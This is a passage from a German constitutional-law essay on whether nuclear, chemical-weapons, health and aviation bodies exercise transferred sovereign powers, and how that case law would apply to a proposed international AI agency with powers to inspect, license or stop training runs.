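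In the plants, IAEA inspectors would mostly observe Euratom's inspections, acting independently only where observation was not enough. The government expected the IAEA to spend much less time on inspections than Euratom. Some visits could still be unannounced.

Euratom and IAEA inspectors might check the same fuel rods in a storage pond. Euratom's regulations bound the operator directly, while the IAEA's right of access was, on the government's reading, only a right against the German state.

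### Where the plant operator's duty comes from

The IAEA's right against Germany did not yet define what an operator had to tolerate. The federal government had hoped that the European Communities would settle this by regulation, but one member state blocked the plan. The government's *Entwurf eines Ausführungsgesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 5. April 1973* (1979) therefore proposed a German statute that would convert Germany's obligation under the agreement into obligations for anyone who produces, stores, processes, uses or transports nuclear material.

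What an operator must allow depends on the inspection:

- In a routine inspection, the inspectors may see the plant's records and enter certain "strategic points", which Euratom has fixed in advance for that plant.
- An ad hoc inspection serves mainly to check the first report on a plant's material, later changes, and imports or exports. Until the strategic points exist, the inspectors may go wherever the first report places the material.
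- A special inspection is possible when the IAEA thinks that the information it has is insufficient. It can extend to further places, but the operator has to open these only once a German authority has named them to her.

Inside, the inspectors may check records and instruments, take independent measurements and install surveillance equipment. They normally watch while the operator's staff take samples, and they can ask for duplicates and have seals attached. They may not disturb the work more than necessary or endanger trade secrets. The Constitutional Court had extended some of the protection of the home to business premises in 1971, so the Bundesrat also wanted visits limited to business hours, and the government agreed.

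The Bundesregierung wrote in the memorandum that if an IAEA inspector went too far, the plant's operator could refuse to let him proceed. Only a German authority could then compel the operator to comply, and it would first have to confirm that the request was in line with the agreement and the detailed annex for the plant. The operator could challenge the authority's decision in an administrative court. If an inspector caused damage, the operator could claim compensation from the Federal Republic as though the inspector were a German official, but not from the IAEA.

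So the operator's duty comes from a German statute. But the IAEA had been inspecting German plants since March 1977, two years before the government introduced the bill. The memorandum does not explain what obliged operators to admit the inspectors during that time. Perhaps nobody needed to ask, since operators had to admit Euratom's inspectors anyway and the IAEA's usually came with them.

### The Additional Protocol

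The 1973 agreement was designed to check the nuclear material that states declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared plants, and the IAEA drew up an Additional Protocol that gives it more information and wider access. Germany and the other Euratom states without nuclear weapons signed their protocol in 1998.

A later German act covers both instruments. Under its second section (gesetze.legal, *§ 2 VerifZusAusfG*), inspections are meant to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material and that there is no undeclared material or undeclared activity of a kind that must be reported. Looking for undeclared material or activity is a much larger task, because inspectors cannot stay at the strategic points. Under the protocol they may, for example, ask at short notice to see any building on a nuclear site and wipe surfaces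 for traces of uranium. They can also visit firms that make certain equipment for the nuclear industry, even if those firms have never handled nuclear material.

The act uses the same legal construction as before. It imposes duties on operators and a further group of persons, and it limits inspections in much the same terms as the 1979 bill. Wider access makes the inspections more intrusive but does not let the inspector issue orders. Whether it makes them a transfer of sovereign powers depends on how much weight one gives to the inspector's inability to issue orders.

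### Chemical plants and challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 13 January 1993 goes further into private industry. It covers many civilian plants because many chemicals that can be used as weapons or to make them also have ordinary uses. Germany is one of the most inspected states because of its strong chemical industry, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Auswärtigen Ausschusses* on a recent amendment of the German rules.

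The Bundesregierung (federal government) again cited Article 59(2) in its approval bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 13. Januar 1993* (1994), this time because the convention also regulated Germany's political relations. The bill let the government put administrative and technical changes to the convention's annexes into force by regulation. That fits the government's view that the convention transferred no sovereign powers, since after Eurocontrol I a minister could not have consented to such a transfer by regulation.

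The details are in a second bill of the same day, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Ausführungsgesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 13. Januar 1993* (1994). Routine inspections cover plants that handle listed chemicals above certain quantities, and most of these plants can be inspected no more than twice a year. The inspectors may enter during business hours, question staff, read files and analyse samples, but they may take samples themselves only if the firm or a German official agrees.

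In a challenge inspection, one member state accuses another of breaking the convention, and the organisation sends a team to investigate. The team can go anywhere, including a military base or a firm that has never made a listed chemical. The accused state has no right to refuse. The organisation's Executive Council can stop the inspection, but only by a three-quarters majority and within twelve hours.

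The bill gave the inspectors wider access in these cases. They could enter outside business hours and check vehicles leaving the site, other than private cars. They could enter homes only to prevent an urgent danger and on a German official's order. They needed an order from a German regional court to search a place for evidence, unless there was no time to obtain one. If somebody claimed that chemical weapons had been used, inspectors could have people examined for traces without their consent, but only on a German official's order.

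That official leads an escort group and gives all the orders needed for the inspection. Inspections normally don't take place without the group. The Federal Export Office was to provide it in civilian plants, and a verification centre of the armed forces was to do so on military sites. A firm can object and sue, but must comply in the meantime, because a lawsuit could otherwise outlast the inspection. Refusing to cooperate could cost the firm up to 50,000 marks, or lead to a prison sentence of up to five years if the refusal was likely to do serious harm to Germany's foreign relations.

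According to the German government, the leader has to give the orders because the convention transfers no sovereign rights to the inspectors. The government added that the words "is authorised", which introduce the list of what the inspectors may do, do not create a supranational relationship of authority. The inspectors can use their powers only as the leader's orders allow.

The act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention is dated 2 August 1994. After long experience with inspections, parliament amended it through the *Gesetz zur Änderung des Ausführungsgesetzes zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen sowie außenwirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2024), which changed, among other things, the rules on who is responsible for the escort group. A 1998 Bundestag bill on the nuclear test ban treaty used the same model and allowed inspections only in the presence of an escort group.

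### Is an inspection a transfer of sovereign powers?

The government's answer serves its own interests, and the Constitutional Court would not have to accept it. In the missile case, the government also denied transferring any sovereign powers, but the Court found that it had.

German legal writing offers support for both sides. König's test is whether a body's acts reach through the state to the individual. By that test the inspectors hold no sovereign powers, because a plant manager may ignore an inspector's instructions until the German escort leader repeats them as an order. Writers also distinguish a transfer from a mere territorial permission, by which a state lets foreign officials act on its soil without opening its legal order to their law. The missile judgment supports the same conclusion, since the court did not treat the stationing of American weapons as a transfer.

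The argument that inspections involve a transfer of sovereign powers starts from the other half of the missile judgment, where the Court did not require direct effect and asked whether Germany had given up an exclusive authority in favour of someone else. German officials who enter a factory and read its files against the owner's will are undoubtedly exercising public power. It is hard to see why the same inspection would be different when chemical weapons inspectors from The Hague carry it out. In a challenge inspection, Germany also does not decide whether the inspectors come, and other states can overrule its objections.

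One can also doubt how independent the escort leader is. The government described him as the person who puts the inspectors' requests into effect through individual orders. If he had to turn every request into an order, the German order would do little more than formalize the inspectors' decision.

The chemical weapons bill required the German official to consider the firm's legitimate interests, particularly its confidential data, and to ensure that the inspectors stayed within the limits of the convention. He could refuse them a sample if the firm also refused, and he normally needed a judge's approval to authorise a search. Under the nuclear rules, a German authority likewise has to check the inspectors' request before it compels an operator to comply. If Germany wrongly refuses access, it breaches its treaty obligations, but the inspectors still cannot force entry.

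The government therefore seems to be right about routine inspections. Challenge inspections are a closer case, because Germany can no longer choose whether one takes place. But an inspection team can do very little without a German official taking part, whereas in the missile case the American President and NATO's commander could use the weapons without one. A court could probably extend the 1984 judgment, but it would have to treat watching and measuring as comparable to giving orders or launching missiles.

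Chemical firms may have more legal protection if, as the government holds, the inspectors have no transferred powers. As things are, a firm can challenge the escort leader's order in a German court with the full protection of Article 19(4), and can claim damages from the Federal Republic. If the inspectors did hold transferred powers, the firm might have to complain to whatever tribunal their organisation provided, and the Constitutional Court would ask only whether that tribunal met the minimum standard. The firm has less protection against decisions made after the inspection, for instance if the organisation draws the wrong conclusion from a sample, because no German official makes them.

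### The health regulations of 2024

Articles 21 and 22 of the World Health Organization (WHO) constitution allow the assembly of its member states to adopt regulations on matters such as quarantine. These regulations bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation in time. The assembly adopted the amendments of 1 June 2024 to the International Health Regulations in this way. Pfeil (2025), in *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung vom 16. Juli 2025*, a statement for the Bundestag's health committee, describes the International Health Regulations as a multilateral treaty to which these articles give a special position.

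The procedure resembles ICAO's in that an amendment binds a state unless the state rejects it by a deadline. Because members can reject amendments, they have not given the assembly power to legislate for them, though this may matter little in practice to a government that misses the deadline.

The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations include a new category of "pandemic emergency", rules for fairer access to health products and more transparency when the facts of an outbreak are unclear (Medellín Fanroth, an der Heiden and colleagues, *Änderungen der Internationalen Gesundheitsvorschriften (2005) auf der 77. Weltgesundheitsversammlung 2024 beschlossen*). The WHO's Director-General decides whether such an emergency exists. This decision can have enormous political effects, but the recommendations that follow are not binding. If he advised Germany to screen passengers at Frankfurt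 airport, for example, Germany could decline.

For German lawyers, the most interesting provision was the amended Article 27 of the regulations, which concerned ships and aircraft. The federal health ministry wrote in its draft approval act that the act and Article 27 together could restrict personal liberty. The Basic Law requires a statute that restricts certain fundamental rights to name them, and quarantining a ship can mean confining the people on board. Article 27 addresses the competent national authority, so a German health officer, not the WHO, would decide to hold the ship. The officer would act under a text that the Bundestag had approved word for word, and the passengers could go to a German court.

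A treaty provision that applies directly does not by itself transfer sovereign powers, because parliament can give a treaty rule the force of German law without letting an international body make further decisions under it.

The debate in Germany began long before the bill. The Bundesregierung's *WHO-Pandemievertrag und Internationale Gesundheitsvorschriften* records that members of the opposition party AfD questioned the government about the plans before the assembly met. Opinions on the outcome still differed at the committee's hearing in October 2025. In *Schriftliche Einreichung im Vorfeld der Anhörung des Ausschusses für Gesundheit*, Villarreal (2025) welcomed the amendments as a success for international efforts to prevent and fight health emergencies.

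The government used a regulation with the Bundesrat's consent for some earlier amendments, which the WHO's assembly had adopted in 2022 (Bundesregierung, 2024), but it introduced a bill for those of 2024. In the covering letter to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu den Änderungen vom 1. Juni 2024* (2025), dated 15 August 2025, the Chancellor's office told the Bundesrat that the bill was especially urgent and relied on the fourth sentence of Article 76(2). That sentence does not apply to bills that transfer sovereign powers, so the government must have assumed that this one transferred none. The assumption seems correct, because any compulsory measure still depends on German authorities.

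### Comparison with Eurocontrol

Setting the four bodies beside Eurocontrol makes it easier to see what they lack:

| Body | What it can do | Can Germany refuse? | Who can compel people in Germany? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Adopt aviation standards | Yes, by filing a difference, except over the high seas | German authorities |
| IAEA | Inspect nuclear material and related sites | Not within the limits of the agreements | German authorities |
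| Chemical weapons organisation | Inspect plants and, after an accusation, any other place | Not a challenge inspection | The German escort leader and courts |
| WHO | Recommend measures and adopt health regulations | Yes, by ignoring advice or by rejecting regulations in time | German health authorities |
| Eurocontrol | Direct aircraft from Maastricht | Not in the individual case | Eurocontrol's controllers |

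The table does not rank the bodies by importance or by how much they limit the German state's freedom. A false declaration about nerve gas matters far more than a late payment for a flight over Belgium, but in 1981 the Constitutional Court held that Eurocontrol's power to bill airlines involved a transfer of sovereign powers. A state accused of hiding chemical weapons also has less choice than Germany had when it decided whether to let Eurocontrol collect German charges for the lower airspace.

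Eurocontrol, by contrast, deals with people directly. Its controllers in Maastricht give instructions straight to pilots over Hanover, as there would be no time to go through a German official. Airlines also owed Eurocontrol's charges because Eurocontrol had set them, and had to take their objections to Brussels. IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors depend on German officials to give orders for them. If a future treaty allowed the inspectors themselves to order a plant manager to open a storeroom, they would hold the same kind of power as the controllers, and parliament would have to approve it under Article 24(1).

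## Whether the decisions are a precedent for an international AI agency

No worldwide body can yet inspect a German data centre or forbid a German firm to train an AI model. Governments and researchers have proposed several bodies with such powers, some modelled on the IAEA or ICAO. If Germany joined one, the case law on Article 24(1) would largely determine whether an ordinary statute was enough to transfer the powers and what legal protection German firms could expect.

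### What governments and researchers have proposed

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when the most advanced models cross certain capability thresholds. Chancellor Friedrich Merz and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen both signed it. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). But the appeal is not binding and leaves the thresholds to later negotiations (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*), and neither the United States nor China signed it.

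The Paris Call of 9 November relies on national authorities. In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories promise to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, and developers promise to remain able to shut down their models. On an international body, the signatories agree only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". The Dutch text lists nine heads of state or government and nine companies, and Germany is not included. The French president later counted 18 leaders and 11 companies, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

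Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). States could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation and nuclear energy because governments hold their makers to account (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so others will have to pursue the framework.

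None of these texts creates a body that could receive sovereign powers. China and 28 other countries did found a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. *The world must decide how to govern AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes it as an attempt to approach AI governance from the viewpoint of the Global South.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, has drafted a much stronger treaty. Its aim is to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every cognitive task, until somebody knows how to build it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure a training run, the computation that produces a model, by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

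- They would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a 2025 model that anyone can download, took about five times as many.
- "Coalition authorities" would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Smaller runs would need no permission.
- Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

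A council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

About 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a narrower proposal in October 2026. They want an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

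Trager (2026) doubts that the United States and China will agree on a binding treaty soon and proposes a standards organisation instead (*Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an article in *Foreign Affairs*). States would write the standards into their own laws, and the organisation would certify the states that comply and encourage them to trade AI technology only with one another. It would not send inspectors into firms, according to Actualno's Bulgarian summary, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*. States could found the organisation within months through a summit declaration, as the G7 did in 1989 with the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering.

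A summit declaration is not normally a treaty and creates no legal personality, so Trager's organisation probably could not receive sovereign powers under Article 24(1) of the Basic Law. As he describes it, the organisation would not need them. A firm in a blacklisted country might lose more than it would through a fine, but the loss would come from foreign governments and customers no longer dealing with it.

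### Five powers under the doctrine

Suppose a treaty sets up a worldwide AI agency with legal personality and its own organs, and Germany joins. A Munich firm then wants to train a large model in a Frankfurt data centre. No German court has ruled on such a body, so the answers in the table are inferences from the earlier cases.

| The agency's power | Is it a transfer? | Do later changes need a new statute under Article 24(1)? | Where can the firm go? |
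|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing standards | No | No | German courts, against the German rule that adopts a standard |
| Receiving reports from the German government | No | No | German courts, against a German demand for information |
| Inspecting the data centre | Probably not if a German official gives the orders; probably yes if the inspectors do | Only if the inspectors gain powers of their own | German courts, or the agency's tribunal if the inspectors give the orders |
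| Licensing the training run | Yes, if a refusal binds the firm directly | Yes, unless the treaty already provides for the change | An independent tribunal |
| Ordering the run to stop | Yes | Yes, unless the treaty already provides for the change | An independent tribunal |

Even if the treaty transferred no sovereign powers, it would need an act of approval under Article 59(2), because it would concern subjects of federal legislation.

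The agency's standards would work like ICAO's, so the Munich firm would have to follow one only after Germany adopted it. Parliament might save itself work by requiring firms to follow the standards "as amended", so that each new version applied as soon as the agency published it. This comes close to letting the agency make German law. The duty would still rest on a German statute that the Bundestag could repeal on its own, though, so it is probably not a transfer. (German constitutional law has separate limits on statutes that refer to rules somebody else will write later.)

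If Germany had to report to the agency, a German authority would first have to collect most of the information from firms, under a German statute. If the agency could instead require a Munich firm to hand over its training records, the demand would bind the firm directly, and Germany would have transferred a sovereign power.

Inspections are harder to classify. If a German official accompanies the inspectors and gives all the orders, as happens at chemical plants, the government would presumably deny that it had transferred any powers, and it would probably be right. But inspectors are allowed to visit most chemical plants no more than twice a year, and Scher and colleagues envisage ongoing access. If an escort sits in the Frankfurt data centre all year and passes on whatever the inspectors ask for, the escort is not really deciding anything.

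Scher and colleagues also want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to show whether the chips' owners are training new models or only running existing ones. A device that only records this is much like the seals that the IAEA attaches in nuclear plants. If the agency could also use it to switch the chips off from abroad, however, it could stop the Munich firm's work without giving anyone an order. Lawyers could argue about whether that was a transfer under the older test of direct effect. Under the missile judgment it almost certainly would be, because Germany would have given up its exclusive authority over a compulsory measure on its own soil.

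Licensing is a transfer of sovereign powers if the agency's refusal makes the training run unlawful without any German decision. The firm would then be in a similar position to an inventor who is refused a patent by the European Patent Office, except that the inventor can usually still build the machine.

Having a German ministry sign the refusal may not change the result, because in the semolina case a German authority signed the notice and the duty still counted as outside law. The result would be different if the treaty only obliged Germany to refuse certain licences and a German statute gave the ministry the power to do so. If the ministry then granted a licence against the agency's wishes, Germany would break the treaty, but the firm could start training. Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues points towards this second arrangement, since each state would itself prohibit and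 prevent dangerous development within its borders.

An order to stop a run that has already begun is the clearest transfer of the five. It resembles the instruction that a controller in Maastricht gives to a pilot over Hanover. As with Eurocontrol's charges, the power would still count as transferred if the agency needed German officers to enforce the order by cutting off the electricity.

### When parliament would have to vote again

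An AI treaty would probably need frequent changes. Better algorithms and data let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations, so Scher and colleagues expect that states may have to adjust the thresholds after the agreement takes effect.

Suppose the agency licenses runs above 10²⁴ operations and its members later lower the threshold to 10²³. Firms and universities that previously needed nobody's permission would then need a license. That goes well beyond sending a combined invoice, even though changing a number looks like the kind of technical step for which Eurocontrol I required no new statute.

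If the treaty provides for adjustments and explains their purpose, the first statute probably covers the new figure, because the Bundestag could foresee the change. If the treaty fixes the figure and does not mention adjustments, the case for another vote is fairly strong.

Parliament would almost certainly have to vote again if the agency moved from regulating computing power to regulating research, because approving research projects is a different kind of power from licensing training runs. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into algorithms that could lead to superintelligence. Article 5(3) of the Basic Law protects the freedom of research, so transferring power over research would also raise the question of whether the agency respected the essence of that right.

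The timing could matter too. In Eurocontrol I, the Federal Constitutional Court said that the date on which a body acquires a power can be part of its integration programme, depending on the nature of the body. A treaty might allow the agency only to publish standards at first, but let it stop training runs once models reach a certain capability. The missile judgment suggests that parliament can approve this in advance, since a transferred power may depend on conditions that never occur. But if the governments later gave the agency that power before the condition was met, they would be changing something that parliament had approved.

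The government could argue for more freedom by citing the missile case, in which the judges accepted a very open-ended treaty because weapons and strategies keep changing. AI has recently changed much faster than missiles did. But the missile case concerned a defensive alliance, and a court that applied its reasoning to an agency with powers over ordinary firms would leave little of the strict rule in Eurocontrol I.

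### The firm's day in court

The Munich firm could challenge a German escort's order in a German administrative court, but it could challenge the agency's own stop order only before the agency's tribunal. That tribunal would have to meet the minimum standard in the 2022 order on the European Patent Office.

Parts of that standard would be awkward to meet. An official who helped to make a decision cannot later judge it, but few people may be able to assess whether a training run is dangerous, and many of them might work for the agency. The agency might also have stopped the run because of a tip from a member state's intelligence service. The firm has a right to comment on the facts, but the member state would want to keep its source secret. None of the main cases under Article 24(1) depended on secret evidence, so it is hard to predict how much the agency could withhold.

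A late judgment would also be of little use to a firm whose expensive chips stood idle in the meantime. In the case of Mr H., the Court counted the staff's ability to ask for interim measures in the Geneva tribunal's favour. A firm should probably be able to ask for them too, though the tribunal would not have to let a possibly dangerous run continue while it considers the case.

Many of the firms most likely to face such orders are American or Chinese. An American developer that rented the Frankfurt data centre could not invoke the Basic Law's substantive fundamental rights before the Federal Constitutional Court, although a German subsidiary might be able to.

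A German court might ignore the agency's immunity to help the firm. The Federal Constitutional Court normally leaves the interpretation of ordinary law to the other courts. But in Eurocontrol I it said that it must take particular care to prevent or correct breaches of international law by German courts, which may require it to examine a case comprehensively. The agency could therefore expect it to look more closely than usual at a judgment that put Germany in breach of the treaty.

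### How close the Eurocontrol orders are

The Federal Constitutional Court's decisions bind all other German courts and authorities, and in the Court's view, so do the main reasons for those decisions. They do not bind the Court itself in the same way, as its changes of position on direct complaints show. So even the most direct precedent would not guarantee how the Court would rule on an AI agency.

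The case for the Eurocontrol orders rests on four similarities.

Like Eurocontrol, an AI agency would be outside the European Union. This made no legal difference in 1981, when Article 24(1) also covered the European Communities. Now that the Union has its own article in the Basic Law, the similarity explains why the Eurocontrol decisions still apply. It does not make Eurocontrol a better precedent than NATO or the European Patent Organisation, which are also outside the Union.

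An international AI agency would also have a very different membership. The judges thought it reasonable to require German firms to go to court in Brussels, but they might not think the same of a court in Beijing. However, their warning that Germany could become incapable of making treaties would carry more weight for a worldwide organisation, because many more governments would have to accept German demands.

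The second similarity is that both bodies would do technical work to prevent disasters. An air traffic controller and an AI agency may both have to stop something quickly because of a danger that the other side cannot see. But the comparison fits the Court's decisions poorly, because they concerned invoices and a programmer's job. Controllers apply agreed distances between aircraft, while experts disagree about which training runs are dangerous. An AI agency would therefore have far more discretion, and the Court has never had to consider how much discretion of that kind parliament can give away.

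The third similarity, authority over private firms, is the most persuasive. X and Y were ordinary businesses. The Court's reasons for calling Eurocontrol's charges sovereign acts would apply equally to the AI agency's licence fees, and even more obviously to the licences themselves.

Still, the firms only wanted access to a German court, not a ruling on how far an international body may restrict their business, and a ban on a firm's main activity is a much greater restriction than a fee. The patent office order is a closer precedent because the boards' decisions took valuable rights away from companies. It is also four decades newer and requires much more judicial independence. But the complaints were inadmissible, so one could argue that the detailed standard for tribunals was unnecessary to the result and does not bind other courts, though the judges used it to show what the complainants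 had failed to argue.

Finally, the power that the Court allowed Germany to transfer to Eurocontrol was a narrow one, to bill for flights in the lower airspace, so the case gives only limited support for a power to shut down an industry's most important projects. The missile judgment upheld a far greater power, and it is closer in subject if governments come to regard advanced AI mainly as a security threat. Scher and colleagues see it that way, and consider a single superintelligence built outside the agreement as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange.

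In its 1984 missile judgment, the Court accepted the privileged position of the United States because of its nuclear arsenal. Scher and colleagues similarly justify the American and Chinese seats on their proposed council by the two countries' lead in AI. But Germany had a right to be consulted about the missiles when there was time, whereas it would have no influence on the council until the council admitted more members. The Court has never decided whether Germany can transfer powers to a body over which it has no influence.

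The missile case was a dispute about the Bundestag's role, so it doesn't show how a firm could defend itself. An agency that only regulated AI also wouldn't easily count as a system of collective security under Article 24(2), where the government has more freedom to develop a treaty.

The claim that Eurocontrol is the most direct precedent is therefore right on one important point, since no other case deals so closely with how far governments can extend a body's powers over firms without returning to parliament. The patent office order is a better guide to the design of a tribunal, and the missile judgment is a better guide to a device that can disable chips without an order to anyone. The Constitutional Court has issued no judgment on inspections, so the only guide there is the government's practice with nuclear and chemical inspectors.

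### Article 23 and the European Union's own powers

Germany may no longer be free to transfer the powers itself, because the European Union already regulates the same models. The Union's AI Act of 2024 covers providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission can demand information from a provider, evaluate a model and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October 2026 that the Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report.

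Under Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, only the Union may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules or alter their scope. The principle comes from a 1971 judgment on the working hours of lorry crews. A worldwide agency that licensed models already covered by the AI Act would very probably affect those rules. The Union already signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in its own name in September 2024.

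If the Union alone joined the agency, Germany would transfer nothing under Article 24(1). The Union's agreements bind its member states under Union law, so a stop order would reach the Munich firm through powers that Germany had already given to the Union. German lawyers would then ask whether the Union may pass some of those powers on to a third body. The Constitutional Court can examine whether the Union has gone beyond the integration programme that parliament approved. A member state could also ask the Union's Court of Justice for an opinion on the treaty before it was concluded.

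But the AI Act does not cover everything an agency might do. It mainly concerns models that firms put on the market, and excludes purely military systems and most research and testing before release. A treaty on secret training runs or military models would lie partly outside it, and national security remains the responsibility of each member state. The most likely result is therefore a mixed agreement, which both the Union and its member states join, much as Germany and Euratom both signed the 1973 agreement with the IAEA. The Bundestag would then have to approve Germany's part.

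Article 23 would govern that part only if the treaty were tied closely enough to the Union. In the patent court case of 2020, the tie was obvious, because only member states could join and the agreement belonged to a package with Union legislation. A treaty creating a worldwide agency would have neither feature. Overlap with the AI Act alone seems too little, because the Union now legislates on so many subjects that, if overlap were enough, hardly any treaty would be left for Article 24(1). The tie would be closer if the treaty made the Commission the agency's inspector in Europe, much as the IAEA relies partly on Euratom.

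Under Article 24(1), an ordinary majority in the Bundestag could give the agency power to stop a training run in Frankfurt. Under Article 23, the same law would probably need two-thirds majorities in both chambers, and any voter could bring a constitutional complaint if it passed without those majorities.

Even an organisation without sovereign powers could conflict with the Union's powers. Trager's proposal works through trade, and the Union has exclusive power over trade policy towards countries outside it. In a video message to the summit in Barbados, President Macron similarly argued that countries or firms should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX. Germany could not impose such a condition alone. If the organisation blacklisted a country, the Union would decide whether that country's AI products could still enter the German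 market.
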